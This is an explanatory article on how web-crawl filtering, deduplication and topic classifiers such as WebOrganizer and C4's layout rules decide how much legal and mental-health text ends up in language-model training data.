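# How data classifiers decide which legal and mental-health text language models learn from

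## From web crawl to training mixture

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when they learn to predict text from trillions of words. Much of that text comes from the web. Crawling the web on this scale is expensive, so most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates from 2007. Developers discard most of its pages. They run each one through a series of fixed rules and classifiers (small statistical models that assign a label or a score) to strip out menus and advertising and to remove duplicates and pages that seem useless or offensive. Many people now ask chatbots about law and mental health, and on those subjects the filters affect whether a model learns from statutes and clinical guidelines or from tenants' forum posts and patients' blogs.

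Even before filtering, the archive represents the web unevenly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe it as monthly partial snapshots, heavy in wikis, news sites and blogs and skewed towards English. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, ran classifiers over more than 90 snapshots and found law, finance and science among the least common subjects. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of pages, and conversation was rare. These shares depend on the classifiers' accuracy, so they are best read as a rough ranking.

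Legal text on the web includes statutes, court judgments, explainers for the public, terms of service, advice forums where people describe a dispute and strangers answer, and first-person accounts of events such as an eviction or arrest. Text about mental health includes clinical guidelines, research papers, clinic pages, news and people's accounts of their own illness or treatment. These texts differ greatly in ways that a filter can detect. A judgment is long, formal prose, while a statute may be mostly numbered fragments. A forum thread has short lines, spelling mistakes and some swearing. A crude harm filter may remove an account of a suicide attempt because of the words it contains. Few studies measure mental health separately from health in general, and results for mental health may differ from the overall figure.

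### The path of a page

Suppose a tenant asks on an advice forum whether a landlord can evict over one late payment. The thread enters the pipeline as raw web code. Text extraction turns that code into plain text, ideally keeping the posts and dropping the login box and sidebar. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version of each page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found too many menus and too much boilerplate in it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, these researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, report that their test models did better when trained on text the researchers had extracted themselves.

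Language identification comes next in many pipelines. A classifier scores the text for each candidate language, and the developers keep the page if the score for the language they want is high enough. For the FineWeb dataset, pages needed an English score of at least 0.65.

Layout rules test surface features of the same text, such as line endings or word length, then keep, trim or remove the page. Penedo and colleagues wrote three of their own, which remove a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the rules removed about 22% of tokens (the words or pieces of words in which developers count training text) and raised the average benchmark score of small test models by about 1%. If most replies in the tenant's thread are as short as "same here, good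 luck", the thread could easily fail the last rule, which cannot distinguish it from a page of navigation links.

Duplicate removal searches the whole collection and keeps one copy of each page or long passage. Exact copies are easy to find. Developers commonly use MinHash to find near-copies by comparing the overlapping word sequences in two pages. Penedo and colleagues computed 112 numerical fingerprints from each page's five-word sequences, arranged them in 14 groups of 8, and counted two pages as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any group matched. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their combined sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% for pages that are three-quarters alike and about 5% for pages that are half alike.

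Removing more duplicates does not always improve the data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, the oldest ones lost up to 90% of their text. In one old snapshot they examined, the remaining tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertising and lists of keywords. They went back to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

Harm filters remove pages that seem offensive, sexual or dangerous, based on the page itself or only its address. Some pipelines use a blocklist of adult websites, while others use a list of forbidden words or a toxicity classifier. C4, an early and still widely used training set, was built by discarding any page that contained even one word from such a list, so a page would have been removed if an angry tenant had used one listed swear word.

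The domain classifier gives each remaining page a subject label, such as law or health, and the quality classifier scores how useful the page is thought to be for training. Sampling then draws the training text from these pages according to a mixture, meaning the share of text that comes from each topic or source, and can repeat pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, sorted its pages into 24 subjects and 20 quality bands, 480 groups in all. The institute allowed the best pages to appear up to seven times, and one of its example settings drops the bottom 40% of a subject.

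The order of the filtering steps varies. Penedo and colleagues applied layout rules both before and after removing duplicates, while Parmar and colleagues removed duplicates first. Ettinger and colleagues checked the language only after applying most of their layout rules. They also published page counts for each stage, which show how many pages each stage removed.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web pages left |
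|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklist, layout rules and language check | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the training mixture | 3.15 billion |

About one page in eighty reached the mixture. The first round removed roughly six of every seven discarded pages, before any domain or quality classifier had run. That round removed every page that the language check did not identify as English. It also removed many duplicates that the next step would have caught, so the removal rate for any one step depends on the steps before it.

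Small losses also add up. If each of six steps keeps 90% of a kind of text, only 53% is left at the end.

### How a small classifier learns from a large one

A large language model can label web pages quite well, but running one over billions of pages costs too much. Developers therefore prompt the large model, called the teacher model, to label a sample of pages, and train a much smaller model to reproduce those labels. They test the small model on labelled pages held back from training, then run it over the whole collection.

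Penedo and colleagues did this to build FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the teacher, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They passed each page through an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression to predict the teacher's score from those numbers. They used 410,000 pages for fitting and the other 50,000 for testing. The trained classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and rounds to a whole score. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

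Labelling pages with the student instead of the teacher saves a lot of computing time. Essential AI, which released a labelled copy of much of Common Crawl, reported in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) that its teacher could label 1.4 pages per second on one chip, while the student, with about a sixtieth of the parameters, could label about 70. The student labelled 23.6 billion pages in about 90,000 chip-hours, a job that would have taken the teacher around 4.7 million.

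A classifier of this sort gives each page a score, and the developers have to choose a threshold below which they drop pages. Precision is the fraction of kept pages that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of relevant pages that are kept. If a collection of 1,000 pages contains 50 about law, and a law classifier with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 60 pages, 40 of them about law, its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might keep 150 pages, 48 of them about law, which would raise recall to 96% but reduce precision to 32%.

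The trade-off between missing relevant pages and keeping irrelevant ones can be severe. Essential AI trained a simple classifier to find mathematics and tested it on pages from 42 websites that people had checked by hand. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 74.6% of the known mathematics pages and kept 3.8% of the whole collection. At 0.1, it found 98.5% but kept 47.9% of the collection. Selecting pages by the teacher model's subject label found 98.0% while keeping only 0.5%, so a better classifier can mostly remove the trade-off. Essential AI did not run this test for law or mental health.

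Penedo and colleagues reported an F1 score of 82% for their classifier (F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), but they treated the teacher model's labels as the truth. If the teacher scores patients' blogs too low, a classifier that copies its labels perfectly will score them too low as well and still get an F1 of 100%. Ettinger and colleagues added a second round of copying by training a faster subject classifier to imitate an existing one, which had itself been trained on a Llama model's labels.

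Essential AI checked its student against two outside models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the score was 0.81 for subjects as broad as mathematics and 0.63 for subjects as narrow as algebra. If the same holds in medicine, mental-health labels would be less reliable than health labels, which may be one reason so few studies report mental-health labels.

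### What developers publish about their filters

Most of the evidence on what these steps do to text comes from four open projects: FineWeb, Olmo 3, Essential-Web and DCLM (DataComp for Language Models). All four publish their data and classifiers, so an outsider can rerun a filter and count what it removes. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, DCLM's developers keep the top 10% of pages by quality score after applying the layout rules and removing duplicates.

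Leading companies publish much less. In 2024 Penedo and colleagues wrote that developers often treat their methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", and Parmar and colleagues made a similar complaint. Companies have since had to disclose a little more because Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a mandatory template (European Commission, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). The summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*), which helps explain why they contain so little about quality filters.

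OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl as a source and mentions "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". The company wrote that its measures for illegal content may include keyword rules and classifiers. It also named legal and government resources among its main crawled sources, a rare mention of either legal or mental-health text. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's optional field for other information about data processing.

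Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) names Common Crawl and describes the company's measures against illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), the company removes duplicates, filters for safety and quality, and removes pornographic or violent content "on a case-by-case basis".

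These companies name the same broad steps as the open projects, and two of them draw on the same archive, so it is reasonable to expect some of the same losses. The size of those losses is unknown because none of these documents gives a threshold or a retention rate for any subject. The companies also have text that the open projects lack. OpenAI and Anthropic both use private datasets from third parties, and OpenAI uses other models to write training text for domains where such text is scarce. This additional text may substitute for some of the pages that web filters remove.

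The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 of the EU summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, and thought about 20 were missing. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. According to its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, there are 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one.

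## How a page gets labelled as law or health

A domain classifier can assign only the labels on its designers' list. If the list has no label that covers housing law, the tenant's eviction thread goes under another subject, and later counts of legal text leave it out. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics, such as Health, and one of 24 formats, such as Personal Blog. Olmo 3's developers sort their pages by its topics, and Essential AI has adopted its formats.

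### How WebOrganizer works

The researchers started from Curlie (a volunteer-run web directory), Google's advertising categories, Wikipedia's subject categories and the names of the most common websites. From these they drafted broad topics and formats, prompted a large model to sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading its answers. They kept the number of categories small so that people could see at a glance what a training set contained. This meant folding rare subjects into larger ones, such as mathematics into Science & Technology. They also merged comment sections with discussion forums, because models were often uncertain which of the two a page was.

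Topic and format are nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues measured their overlap as 2*I*(*T*;*F*) / (*H*(*T*) + *H*(*F*)), where *H* is the uncertainty about each label on its own and *I* is how much knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for labels that determine each other, and here it was about 0.10. Knowing that a page is about health therefore does little to predict whether it is a research paper or a patient's blog. The researchers also had an algorithm group pages by similarity, without giving it any definitions. Its 24 groups overlapped much more with the topics (0.46) than with the formats (0.13), so this kind of grouping would tend to put the paper and the blog together.

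The teacher model was Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. For each page, the prompt contained the web address, up to 50,000 characters of text and the 24 definitions, lettered A to X. The researchers shuffled the definitions every time so that a topic's place in the list would not affect the answer. They added five worked examples of difficult pages, each with an explanation of the right label. They told the model to choose the most prominent topic if a page had several, to ignore the format when choosing the topic, and not to rely on words that a page happened to share with a definition. They also specified that a research paper about legal issues does not belong to the format Legal Notices, which is for things like terms of service and privacy policies.

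The teacher answered with a letter, but the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each of the 24 letters. A page about police reform might get 0.55 for Politics, 0.40 for Crime & Law and 0.05 for all other topics combined. They then trained the small classifier to reproduce all 24 probabilities. In the standard form of this method, training minimises −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the teacher's probability for topic *k* and *q*ₖ is the classifier's. The sum is smallest when the two sets match, so the classifier can learn that the page is a borderline case between Politics and Crime & Law. Developers lose this information when they put each page in a single topic group.

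The researchers trained one classifier for topics and another for formats, each in two stages. The classifiers first learned from a million pages labelled by a much smaller and cheaper model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave them practice on a wide range of pages. They then learned from 80,000 pages with better labels from the 405B model. Adding the first stage raised accuracy on the worst topic from 84.3% to 87.1%, and on the worst format from 74.1% to 80.5%.

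Each classifier has 140 million parameters and reads at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Many court judgments are longer than that, so their labels are based only on the opening part of the text. The classifiers also receive the page's URL, which raises accuracy from 88.9% to 91.8% for formats and from 92.1% to 93.5% for topics.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The topic classifier matched the teacher on 93.5% of test pages overall and on 87.1% for the worst topic. For formats, the figures were 91.8% and 80.5%. These figures leave out the hardest pages, because Wettig and colleagues counted only pages where the teacher put at least 75% of its probability on one label, which was 86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats. Many of the excluded pages are probably about law or mental health, since both overlap with politics, money and family life.

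Agreement on topic across all pages would be at least 0.86 × 93.5%, or about 80%, even if the classifier disagreed with the teacher on every page that the researchers left out. If it agreed on half of those pages, the total would be about 87%. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the teacher was not perfectly consistent. When the researchers reshuffled the definitions and examples, the teacher repeated its own topic label on only 98% of the confident pages.

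The researchers do not name the worst topic, but it scored 87.1%, so the classifier must have reached at least that on both law and health, again only on confident pages. For a rare subject, though, a classifier can score this well and still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 30 pages in 1,000 are about law, and that a classifier finds 27 of them, or 90%. If it also labels just 1% of the other 970 pages as law, that adds about 10 wrong ones, and more than a quarter of its "law" pages are about something else.

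No people took part in this test, so the teacher's own mistakes do not show up in it.

### Where law and health stop

The definitions in the prompt include rules for borderline subjects. Several of these rules assign legal and mental-health text to a different topic from the one where a reader would first look for it.

| Subject of the page | WebOrganizer topic |
|---|---|
| Law in general, crime, policing | Crime & Law |
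| Financial crime and litigation | Finance & Business |
| Taxes, regulations, insurance | Finance & Business |
| Law-making, social issues, activism | Politics |
| Renting and real estate | Home & Hobbies |
| Family, friends, relationships | Social Life |
| Medicine, mental health, wellness, nutrition science, veterinary science | Health |
| Health insurance | Finance & Business |

The rule on "financial crime and litigation" is ambiguous. It excludes only lawsuits about money from Crime & Law if "financial" applies to both nouns, but all lawsuits if it applies only to "crime". The first reading is more natural, but the teacher may not have applied the rule the same way every time.

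The tenant's thread is about renting, so it probably goes to Home & Hobbies, along with gardening and pets. A post about a custody fight could easily end up in Social Life, and one about unfair dismissal in Finance & Business, which includes human resources. Crime & Law is therefore a poor measure of legal text as a whole. It should capture criminal trials and policing fairly well, but it probably misses much of the civil law that people meet in daily life. A filter that favours Crime & Law may not increase the share of tenants' questions in the training data, and they may be removed if it cuts Home & Hobbies.

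Health, by contrast, covers too much. A clinical guideline on depression shares the label with diet tips and advice on vaccinating a dog, so a figure for Health may not hold for mental health. The topic also misses some relevant text, since a post about an abusive partner or a painful divorce may describe serious distress and still count as Social Life. None of the 24 definitions mentions psychology, so the teacher may label psychology text as Health, Science & Technology, or perhaps Literature, which includes philosophy and related subjects.

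The formats help distinguish professional text from personal accounts, but they suit legal text badly. Legal Notices covers terms of service, disclaimers, privacy policies and licences. A court hearing transcript counts as an Audio Transcript, and a law-review article counts as Academic Writing. Statutes and judgments have no format of their own, so a classifier has to put them in the nearest one, perhaps Legal Notices or Knowledge Article.

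First-person accounts fall under at least four formats. The same story of a breakdown would be labelled Personal Blog on the writer's own site, Comment Section in a discussion forum, and Q&A Forum on a site built around questions. If a professional writer published it as a memoir, it would be labelled Nonfiction Writing. Estimating how much of this text a filter removes therefore requires adding up several formats, even though most of what they contain is about other things.

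Wettig and colleagues acknowledge many valid ways to divide the web. They suggest that future systems could give a page several labels when a single label does not fit.

### A classifier trained on Google's labels

Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their domain classifier on a million Common Crawl pages and 500,000 Wikipedia articles. They labelled the web pages with a commercial Google service instead of a prompted language model. Google Cloud says the service sorts text into more than 700 categories, including Law & Government and Health. The researchers used 27 broad labels, many with the same names as Google's. The version of the classifier that NVIDIA released has 26 labels.

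Human annotators labelled 500 pages to test the classifier. It matched their labels on 77.9% of the pages, and Google's own service matched them on 77.5%. The difference is about two pages, far less than the sampling error of around 3.6 percentage points either way. The 77.9% can't be compared directly with WebOrganizer's 93.5%, because the two teams used different labels and pages, and matching a person is harder than matching a teacher model on pages where the teacher was confident. The 77.9% is still the better guide to how often a reader would agree with a subject label. However, it is an average over all subjects, and 500 pages spread over 27 labels are too few to give a reliable figure for law.

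Some of this system's 27 subject labels, such as News and Online Communities, would be formats in WebOrganizer. A newspaper report of a murder trial could be labelled News instead of Law and Government, and the tenant's thread could be labelled Online Communities, Real Estate or Law and Government. The researchers found that law is among the scarcest subjects on the web, but while part of that scarcity is probably real, part may arise because some legal text gets other labels. Law is less scarce in WebOrganizer's count. In Wettig and colleagues' cleaned sample of Common Crawl, Crime & Law held 3.1% of tokens and ranked 14th of 24 topics, while Health held 6.5% and ranked fifth. These are shares of text, not pages, so they would favour law if legal pages are longer than average.

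Parmar and colleagues also have a label called Sensitive Subjects, which they list without defining. A page about suicide or self-harm might get that label, or Health, or People and Society, so counting only the Health label could miss some of the most serious writing about mental health. The researchers found that most pages under Sensitive Subjects were news articles, and they inferred that the label covers reports on matters such as war and protests. First-person accounts of suicidal thoughts can therefore make up only a minority of these pages, even if the classifier gives all of them this label.

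A second classifier from the same team sorts pages into 11 types, such as news, blogs and online comments. People labelled its training pages under instructions to mark text with toxic, lewd or profane language as "miscellaneous" by default. The count of conversations and comments could therefore miss an angry tenant's thread because it contains swearing. Conversation was rare in the researchers' results, and this rule may have made it look slightly rarer than it is.

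### Library codes in Essential-Web

Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* labels each page's subject using the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart to the Dewey Decimal System used in libraries. Each extra digit narrows the subject, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Each page gets a code at all three levels, plus labels for page type, the reader's likely level of education, depth of reasoning, technical correctness and errors in text extraction. There are 12 categories in all.

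In every category, a page has one primary label and may have a different secondary one. A judgment about compulsory treatment in a psychiatric hospital could have law as its primary label and medicine as its secondary one. The rules for deciding borderline cases therefore matter somewhat less, provided that whoever uses the data searches the secondary labels too. Developers can build a specialised training set by filtering on several categories at once, for instance by selecting medical pages that are technically correct. Essential AI built a medical dataset this way and trained models on it.

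Dewey's system dates from the 19th century, and its divisions do not suit modern mental health care. It places psychology (150) in the same top-level class as philosophy, law (340) in the social sciences and medicine (610) in technology. Psychiatry comes under medicine, at 616.89. Essential-Web stops at three digits, so if its codes follow Dewey's here, a page about schizophrenia shares code 616 with pages about cancer and heart disease. A page about the psychology of emotion is under 15, in a different top-level class, so a search for medicine alone would miss it.

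The first digit of the code groups law with economics and education, and medicine with engineering. Developers need at least the second digit to find law or medicine, and the third to get closer to mental health, but longer codes are less reliable.

Essential AI measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, instead of the percentages WebOrganizer used. The standard form of kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected from chance. The correction makes little difference here because, with 24 topics of the sizes in WebOrganizer's sample, chance agreement would be only about 5%, and 93.5% agreement would become a kappa of roughly 0.93. On Essential AI's measure, its classifier scored within 3% of its teacher, the much larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

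### Olmo 3's faster copy

Even a small classifier takes a long time to run over billions of pages, so Ettinger and colleagues used fastText to make a simpler copy of WebOrganizer's topic classifier. FastText turns each word, and often each short sequence of words, into a list of numbers, averages the lists and applies a linear classifier to the result. It is very fast, but averaging discards most of the word order.

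Ignoring word order should hardly matter for many pages, since a page full of drug names and dosages is about health in any order. WebOrganizer's boundary rules are harder to apply from vocabulary alone. "Court", "plaintiff" and "damages" appear both in a suit over misleading accounts, which belongs in Finance & Business, and in a suit over police violence, which belongs in Crime & Law. The classifier has to rely on other words, such as "shareholders" or "officer", and may mislabel a page that has few of them. The 93.5% figure is for the original classifier. The copy can add its own errors, which seem most likely on pages near a boundary.

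Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages by topic but not by format. A judgment, a newspaper report about it and the defendant's own blog can all fall into the Crime & Law group, where their ranking depends only on the quality classifier. The researchers also applied WebOrganizer's topics to 108 million PDF documents, most from a crawl that focused on academic sites. Because WebOrganizer was trained on web pages, its accuracy on medical and legal papers could be higher or lower than the published figures.

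### Six pages under three sets of labels

The table below uses six invented pages to show how much the choice of labels matters. The labels come from a reading of the published lists and rules, not from a classifier, and Dewey's numbers stand in for Essential-Web's codes. An asterisk marks a label that a written rule settles directly. The others are judgment calls, and the table gives both labels where two seem plausible. Olmo 3 has no column of its own because it uses WebOrganizer's topics.

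| Page | WebOrganizer | Parmar and colleagues | Essential-Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute on eviction | Crime & Law, or Home & Hobbies | Law and Government | 34 (law) |
| Investors' suit over misleading accounts | Finance & Business* | Finance, or Law and Government | 34 (law) |
| Bill to shorten prison sentences | Politics* | Law and Government | 34 (law), or 36 (social problems) |
| Patient's post about an insurer that refused to pay for therapy | Finance & Business* | Health, or Finance | 36 (includes insurance), with 61 (medicine) second |
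| Blog post on grief after a brother's suicide | Health, or Social Life | Sensitive Subjects, Health, or People and Society | 15 (psychology), or 36 (social problems) |
| Psychology paper on memory | Science & Technology, or Health | Science | 15 (psychology) |

The first three pages are legal by any ordinary standard. A developer who collected legal text with WebOrganizer's Crime & Law label would get at most one of them, but would get two or three with either the Law and Government label or code 34. If one dataset has a lower share of law than another, the only reason may therefore be that they use different lists of labels.

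Results for the other three pages are just as uneven. WebOrganizer's Health label would find between none and two of them. A search for medicine in Essential-Web would find none by primary label, and one if it included secondary labels. The clearest loss is the insurance post, which contains a patient's experience of seeking treatment and perhaps a useful account of how to appeal. WebOrganizer's rule on health insurance puts it with credit cards and marketing, so developers who raised the share of Health to improve a model's answers about therapy would add no pages like it.

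The grief post is the hardest to place. Under WebOrganizer, its label depends on whether the writer writes more about the brother and the family or about symptoms and counselling, so two posts by the same person could get different labels. The Olmo 3 developers rank pages for quality only against others on the same topic, so one post would have to rank well among medical articles and the other among posts about friendship and dating.

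## How statutes, judgments and medical papers get in

A statute has to get through text extraction and the layout rules before a domain classifier can label it. Courts and legislatures publish much of their work as PDF files, but the tools that extract text for FineWeb and for Olmo 3's web pages read HTML, the code of ordinary web pages. A statute that does appear as a web page can still fail the layout rules, because it consists largely of numbered clauses that end in semicolons instead of full stops. Legal writing also repeats standard wording, and duplicate removal deletes the repeats.

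### The C4 rules

Most pipelines for Common Crawl still rely on the same kinds of fixed rule, according to *FLUX* (2026), and many of those rules go back to C4. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, explain how they made C4 from the April 2019 snapshot. Their rules for lines and pages were to:

- keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark;
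- keep a line only if it has at least five words;
- delete any line that mentions "terms of use", a "privacy policy" or "cookie policy", or the use of cookies;
- drop any page with fewer than three sentences;
- keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once.

They also deleted lines containing "Javascript", dropped pages with a curly bracket or placeholder text, and applied the list of forbidden words. Published descriptions of C4 differ. Another version of the same paper gives the minimums as three words a line and five sentences a page, and leaves out the rule on policy phrases. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) gives those same minimums.

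The developers meant the rule on policy phrases to remove website footers, but it also removes text from legal writing about those policies. If a court rules on whether a company broke its own privacy policy, the rule deletes every line of the judgment that names the policy, and on many websites a line is a whole paragraph. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule removed less than 0.5% of tokens overall, but the share is probably much larger for writing on the law of online contracts and data protection.

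### A statute, line by line

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, which permits fair use of copyrighted works, is short and, like all federal statutes, in the public domain. The table shows how C4's two line rules apply to it when each clause is on its own line, as websites usually print it. Word counts include clause numbers.

| Line of section 107 | Words | Ends in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 7 | No punctuation | Deleted |
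| Opening text: fair use is not infringement, and courts must consider four factors | 81 | Dash | Deleted |
| (1) Purpose and character of the use | 23 | Semicolon | Deleted |
| (2) Nature of the work | 7 | Semicolon | Deleted |
| (3) Amount used | 19 | "; and" | Deleted |
| (4) Effect on the work's market or value | 17 | Full stop | Kept |
| Closing sentence on unpublished works | 28 | Full stop | Kept |

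Two of the seven lines survive, with 45 of the 182 words. The statement that fair use does not infringe copyright is gone, and the closing sentence refers to "all the above factors" when only one is left. The full section has three sentences, enough to pass the page rule, but the surviving text has at most two. If C4 counts sentences after deleting lines, it drops the whole page unless the page also contains other text, such as editors' notes.

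The definition of disability in the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers mental as well as physical impairments, would lose text in the same way. It has three lettered clauses. The first describes an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and the second a record of such an impairment. Neither ends in a full stop, so only the third would be kept. It covers people "regarded as having such an impairment", but without the first clause nothing explains which impairments count.

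These results depend on the line breaks. If the extraction tool joined all the clauses of section 107 into one paragraph, that paragraph would end in a full stop and C4 would keep everything except the heading.

mC4 is C4's multilingual successor. Many languages do not use English end marks, so its developers instead required at least three lines of 200 or more characters (*mT5*, 2020). Section 107 has only one line that long, so a foreign statute with the same layout would fail.

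### Which rules developers still use

Several recent pipelines have dropped the strict line-ending rule. Penedo and colleagues found that it removed about 30% of all tokens by itself, while C4's other layout rules together removed about 7%. For FineWeb, they kept the other rules and replaced this one with their milder 12% test. Section 107 passes that test because 29% of its lines end in punctuation, though a page containing only that section might still be too short. A sentence spread over nine lines, with a single full stop at the end, would fail at 11%, and many statutory definitions are longer than that. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb, so it inherits these losses.

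The Allen Institute had made the opposite choice for an earlier dataset. According to *Dolma* (2024), its developers kept only one C4 rule, the line-ending rule, which marked 22.73% of characters for removal. In their tests, this rule alone worked better than the full set of C4 rules. The steps Ettinger and colleagues list for Olmo 3 no longer include it.

Some of the Olmo 3 rules could still remove legal text. Ettinger and colleagues delete lines with too many digits, and statutes are full of section numbers. They also drop a page if it has fewer than five sentences, or if at least 20% of its sentences look questionable, for example because they contain many capitalised words. Contracts capitalise defined terms such as "Tenant" and "Premises". The check on sentences removed only 3.65% of the original pages, while limits on page length removed 40% and limits on symbols removed 22%. Ettinger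 and colleagues give no separate figures for law.

C4-style rules were still in use in 2026, when *MoganBert-TR* (2026) described a Turkish pipeline that applies them even to pages that had already passed through a multilingual version of FineWeb. NVIDIA's software for preparing training data includes a function adapted from C4 that discards text containing phrases such as "terms of use" (NVIDIA, *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*). The software's list of marks that can end a line has no semicolon (NVIDIA, *nemo_curator.stages.text.utils.constants*). Developers can switch such functions off, so their inclusion does not show how many training sets they affect.

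Large models may not need all of this cleaning. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on an unfiltered pool of web text with models trained on several filtered versions of it. With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst average loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but with enough compute it gave the best. If that holds for law, developers of the largest models could keep badly laid-out statutes with little harm to performance.

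### Copies and standard wording

Judgments quote the same statutes, landlords use the same printed leases, and US states often pass the same model law with small changes. Near-copy removal works on whole pages. Suppose two states' versions of a model law on evictions share 90% of their combined word sequences. With FineWeb's settings, the calculated chance that they are flagged as near-copies is more than 99.9%. Penedo and colleagues then keep one page at random, so a model could learn one state's notice period but not the other's.

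The choice of copy also matters when a law has changed. Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently crawled version, which is more likely to show current law. Parmar and colleagues found that prioritizing older documents gave an average benchmark score of 60.5, against 58.9 for prioritizing recent ones. But none of those benchmarks tests legal knowledge, and an old version of a law may give the wrong answer to a legal question.

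Ettinger and colleagues also remove repeated passages within pages. They look for stretches of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, that occur more than once, and keep at least one occurrence. This step removed 14% of the remaining text. Section 107 is about twice the minimum length, so a judgment that quotes it in full could lose the quotation and keep the discussion of it, if the copies match character for character. The step can also remove original text, because when repeated passages surround a stretch and cover at least 80% of it, they delete the whole stretch. A judgment made up mostly of standard paragraphs could therefore lose the finding that decided the case.

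### Legal lines that a language model rejected

Layout rules let a lot of clutter through, and some researchers have used language models to find it. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label each line of 20,000 FineWeb pages as clean or with a description of what was wrong. The model produced 547 different labels for the problems. The researchers discarded rare and unreliable labels, then used a second model to sort the rest into eight low-quality categories, in addition to Clean.

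One of the eight categories, Legal & Administrative Content, held 2,992 of the 328,472 lines, or 0.91% of all lines and 6.6% of the low-quality ones. Its most common labels included "legal disclaimer", "legal reference" and "terms and conditions reference", so a lot of this text is probably footers. Bibliographical & Citation References was larger, at 2.67% of all lines. Judgments and medical papers both depend on citations, which readers need in order to check claims about what a court held or a trial found.

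Other common low-quality labels were "emotional content", "personal opinion" and "informal language". All three could apply to a line from a patient's account of depression. Henriksson and colleagues count ordinary blogs and forum posts as high-quality text, but the model did not always follow that standard. They noticed that it sometimes marked mild phrases such as "shut up" as toxic.

Two people checked GPT-4o mini's labels on 726 lines. Their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, averaged 0.70. The researchers then trained a small classifier to copy the labels. It correctly labelled 66% of the legal and administrative lines and mislabelled another 23% as clean. GPT-4o mini was given up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, but the classifier processes each line separately. This is a disadvantage for statutes, because a clause such as "a record of such an impairment; or" looks like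 a broken sentence without the lines around it.

The classifier removed 8% of the data from about 15 million pages at a threshold of 0.5 and 25% at 0.9. GPT-4o mini had rejected only about 14% of lines, so the stricter setting must also delete many lines that GPT-4o mini would have kept. Small models trained on either filtered version matched the best score of the model trained on unfiltered data in about a third less training time. The only benchmark was HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a description of an everyday situation and doesn't require knowledge of statutes.

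### Collections from outside the web

Developers can avoid many of these losses by adding text from specialist collections. Parmar and colleagues recommended Court Listener, a free database of US court decisions, and academic papers, because law and science are scarce in web crawls. The Pile, an early open training set, had already included sets called FreeLaw and PubMed Central (*Datasheet for the Pile*, 2022). In 2022 Henderson and colleagues released Pile of Law, 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text in English.

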